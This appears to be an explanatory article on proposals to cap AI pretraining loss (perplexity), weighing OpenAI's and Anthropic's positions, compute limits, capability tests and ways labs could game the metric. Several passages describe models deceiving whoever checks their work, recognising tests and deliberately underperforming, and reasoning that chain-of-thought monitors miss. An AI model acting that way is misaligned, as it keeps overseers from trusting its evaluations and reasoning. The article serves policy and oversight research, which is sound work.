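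Evidence from outside OpenAI supports this last point. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without writing out its reasoning. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain this ability, which chain-of-thought monitoring misses. The restraint would be only partial, because a change in a model's design can also increase the ability. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything.

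*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare across laboratories, they don't account for progress outside pretraining, and they don't correspond to tests that a developer could act on. The fourth difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because the entropy of the test text is unknown. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.65 nats per token, going from a loss of 0.75 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.40, the same step would remove a seventh. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow very different amounts of progress.

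### What Altman and Brockman added

Altman and Brockman argue more broadly, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026), a researcher on online learning, quotes their two principles, that the limits on how smart superintelligence becomes should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes thought this amounted to having no limits.

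The essay calls perplexity a way to measure progress, but perplexity has no human reference point. For example, a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't correspond to any known level of human ability. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need some other measurement as well.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said that his company had also delayed pretraining its next model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic based the delay on a standard of safety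 work rather than an agreed number.

### What is still missing

Nobody has proposed a number for the first limit, and Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 for further transformative abilities is only a forecast. He also has not said when the limit would start or who would enforce it, and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer in their essay. In September, Pachocki had suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards, but he did not say which should. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, responded to early criticism by saying the company wasn't making a specific proposal. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the safety standards that laboratories agreed to establish under a White House accord.

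The date matters because the loss is falling fast. OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the period since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. If the recent rate continues, developers may have only weeks to agree on a limit of 0.70 before one of them passes it.

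### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He has a similar goal of preventing AI systems from improving their own successors without human oversight. He also accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A developer could therefore use small training runs to learn whether a planned model would break a limit before paying to train it. With most capability tests, the developer could be sure only once the model exists. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

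oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can move the number through their choice of training method and test format, and a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first objection is hard to dispute because GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss. Nearly any limit would have allowed both or neither, even though they are 22 points apart on the capability index. A limit could still be useful. Ivanov concludes from his results on open models that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that the results also apply to the leading closed models, which he calls far from certain. He thinks halving the speed would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

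The slowdown could easily be smaller than Ivanov's estimate, because companies under a limit would move much of their computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But gains from later training could shrink if developers had to keep using base models of the same quality.

### Would more reinforcement learning be more dangerous?

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn any method that earns the reward, including deceiving whoever checks the work. Kaplan's warning rests on this mechanism, and Pachocki described a similar danger in September. He wrote that a model whose reasoning seems well-meaning can learn to bend that reasoning to reach very difficult goals if developers train it hard enough on them. He thought recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

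But a limit could also make models easier to monitor. With the base model held fixed, more of any new ability would have to come from written reasoning, which people and monitoring programs can read. The benefit depends on whether that reasoning stays honest, and heavy reinforcement learning could undermine that too. A limit might therefore produce models that have worse intentions but are easier to catch. No published experiment has compared the sizes of these two effects.

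Kaplan also warns, according to Lorica, that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods. Lifting the limit could release a year's worth of improvements at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the same objection and adds that the pause would probably end abruptly if China stole the accumulated methods. He would limit AI research as a whole, and he doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

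### Making the number worse on purpose

Competition normally gives developers a reason to lower their loss, and low loss on new text is difficult to fake. A limit on perplexity would give them a reason to report a high loss, which is much easier to produce. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any word with a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains such a word, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

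A much smaller distortion would be enough to get around a limit. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and a developer divides the model's probability for each of those tokens by 500 million, the loss on each rises by 20 nats and the average loss rises by 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then measure 0.71 and comply with a limit that forbids losses below 0.70. Ivanov admits that the example is stupid, but suspects that laboratories could get away with more sensible versions.

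Changing the temperature or end marker would produce one such version, since both changes greatly altered perplexity in speech recognition with little or no effect on errors. Leaving out learning-rate decay would produce another. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, this raised the loss but gave better assistants. A developer might therefore do it for good reasons, and an inspector would have to decide whether it counted as evasion.

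An inspector who had the base model could catch crude tricks. They could find the missing letter by checking the loss on each token, and undo an artificial flattening of the probabilities by fitting the best temperature. They could also train the model briefly on similar text. If the loss quickly fell below the limit, that would suggest the model had the knowledge all along. An inspector couldn't run these checks if the laboratory published only an average loss.

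Stein-Perlman considers perplexity very easy to game, but Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its model's predictions on the test text. Larsen and colleagues call perplexity gameable, but less so than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

### Different texts and different tokens

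A single limit can't apply to the laboratories' published losses as they stand, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different code and different tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token might be 0.78 and 0.65, and a minimum of 0.70 would allow only the first.

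Tokens alone probably don't explain the gap between the companies. OpenAI's best model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, so for tokens alone to explain the gap, Anthropic would have to split the same code into more than three times as many tokens. The rest presumably comes from the code itself, some of which may be much more repetitive. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this is why Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves.

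One way around the problem would be to limit how far each company's loss may fall below that of its current model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks it's fine if the numbers can't be compared across companies at first, because the path within each company matters most. But equal drops would not mean equal progress, since a fall of 0.03 is 4% of OpenAI's loss and 13% of Anthropic's. Such limits would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limits began, which could make it hard to get the others to agree.

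A shared private test set, scored in bits per byte, would remove both differences. The text would have to be newer than all the models' training data and stay secret. It would also need replacing now and then. Each new text would have a different entropy, so someone would have to run the older models on it to recalculate the limit.

The choice of text would still favour some companies. If the test were mostly code, a company with a specialised programming model would reach the limit sooner than one with an equally capable general model. A mixture of texts would reduce this unfairness.

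Another weakness is that each company currently measures its own models. An outside evaluator could address this by running the test, checking its format and inspecting the predictions. The evaluator would need access to the base model, one of a laboratory's most closely guarded secrets, and would also have to confirm that the laboratory went on to train that same model and not a better one. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests embedding evaluators in the laboratories. Even if the measurement were done honestly, it would not show how much reinforcement learning the laboratory does afterwards.

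### Compute limits

The main alternative to a loss limit is a limit on compute. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the compute that AI companies spend on making AI more capable, through legislation or voluntary commitments. They set three requirements for a definition of such spending: restricting it must slow progress substantially, the restriction must still do so if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and experts must largely agree on what counts.

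Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that exempts some safety work and access for outside users, but they would rather count too much than too little. Unlike a loss limit, a limit based on their definition would apply to reinforcement learning, and it would slow the search for new methods as long as that search takes large amounts of compute.

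A compute limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, a company held to the same amount of compute can do what once took twice as much. A loss limit doesn't have this problem, at least in pretraining, because it applies to the result. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency, though he is unsure that it's exactly the right measure.

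Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the loss limit, under which nobody would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals, and could be part of the best arrangement. (Westover co-wrote both this analysis and the compute definition.) Stein-Perlman's first choice is also a limit on compute, followed by delays in deployment.

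### Capability tests and Kaplan's alternative

Capability tests measure the finished model, so they include what reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning add. They can also directly measure how well a model does AI research, which is the most relevant ability for a limit meant to prevent uncontrolled self-improvement. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Pachocki expects them to get better at this. A model could deliberately fail in order to look weak. Base-model loss is less exposed to that problem, although a developer can still distort it.

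Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. He thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters but is still highly useful, and a good candidate for one measure among several. He wants Google and other labs to publish their figures too. METR's Ajeya Cotra was also glad that OpenAI had published its figures, and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible arrangements.

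Kaplan proposed an alternative four days after Mowshowitz's complaint. According to oaoage, he wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are more closely related than loss to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to reduce to a single threshold, and a laboratory that wanted to continue could dispute each of them. Pachocki also asked for limits based on "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear in headlines about a single speed limit. An agreement could use loss to decide when a planned model needs extra scrutiny, and the other measures to decide whether its developer may continue.

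Companies that don't join would be a problem for any of these limits. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a loss limit halved the speed of progress, participants would lose about six months of progress in a year, which could be their entire lead.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

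The laboratories could resolve much of the disagreement with data they already have or could collect. They could start with the test described earlier, which applies the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. If a weaker base model soon stopped improving, a loss limit would restrain finished models more than Kaplan expects. If it caught up with the stronger ones, the limit would mostly change how companies reach the same abilities.

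To test whether reinforcement learning is the more dangerous path, researchers would need pairs of equally capable models, one with a better base and the other with more reinforcement learning, so they could compare how often each misbehaves and how often monitors detect it. draganover asks all leading laboratories to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their finished models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has. The argument for including perplexity in a limit would be strong if that relation held across companies and designs, but much weaker if it failed for looped transformers or models trained with heavy reinforcement learning.

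Evasion is the easiest to test. One team could try to raise a model's measured loss above a limit while keeping its abilities, and a second team could try to detect this with only the access a real inspector would have.
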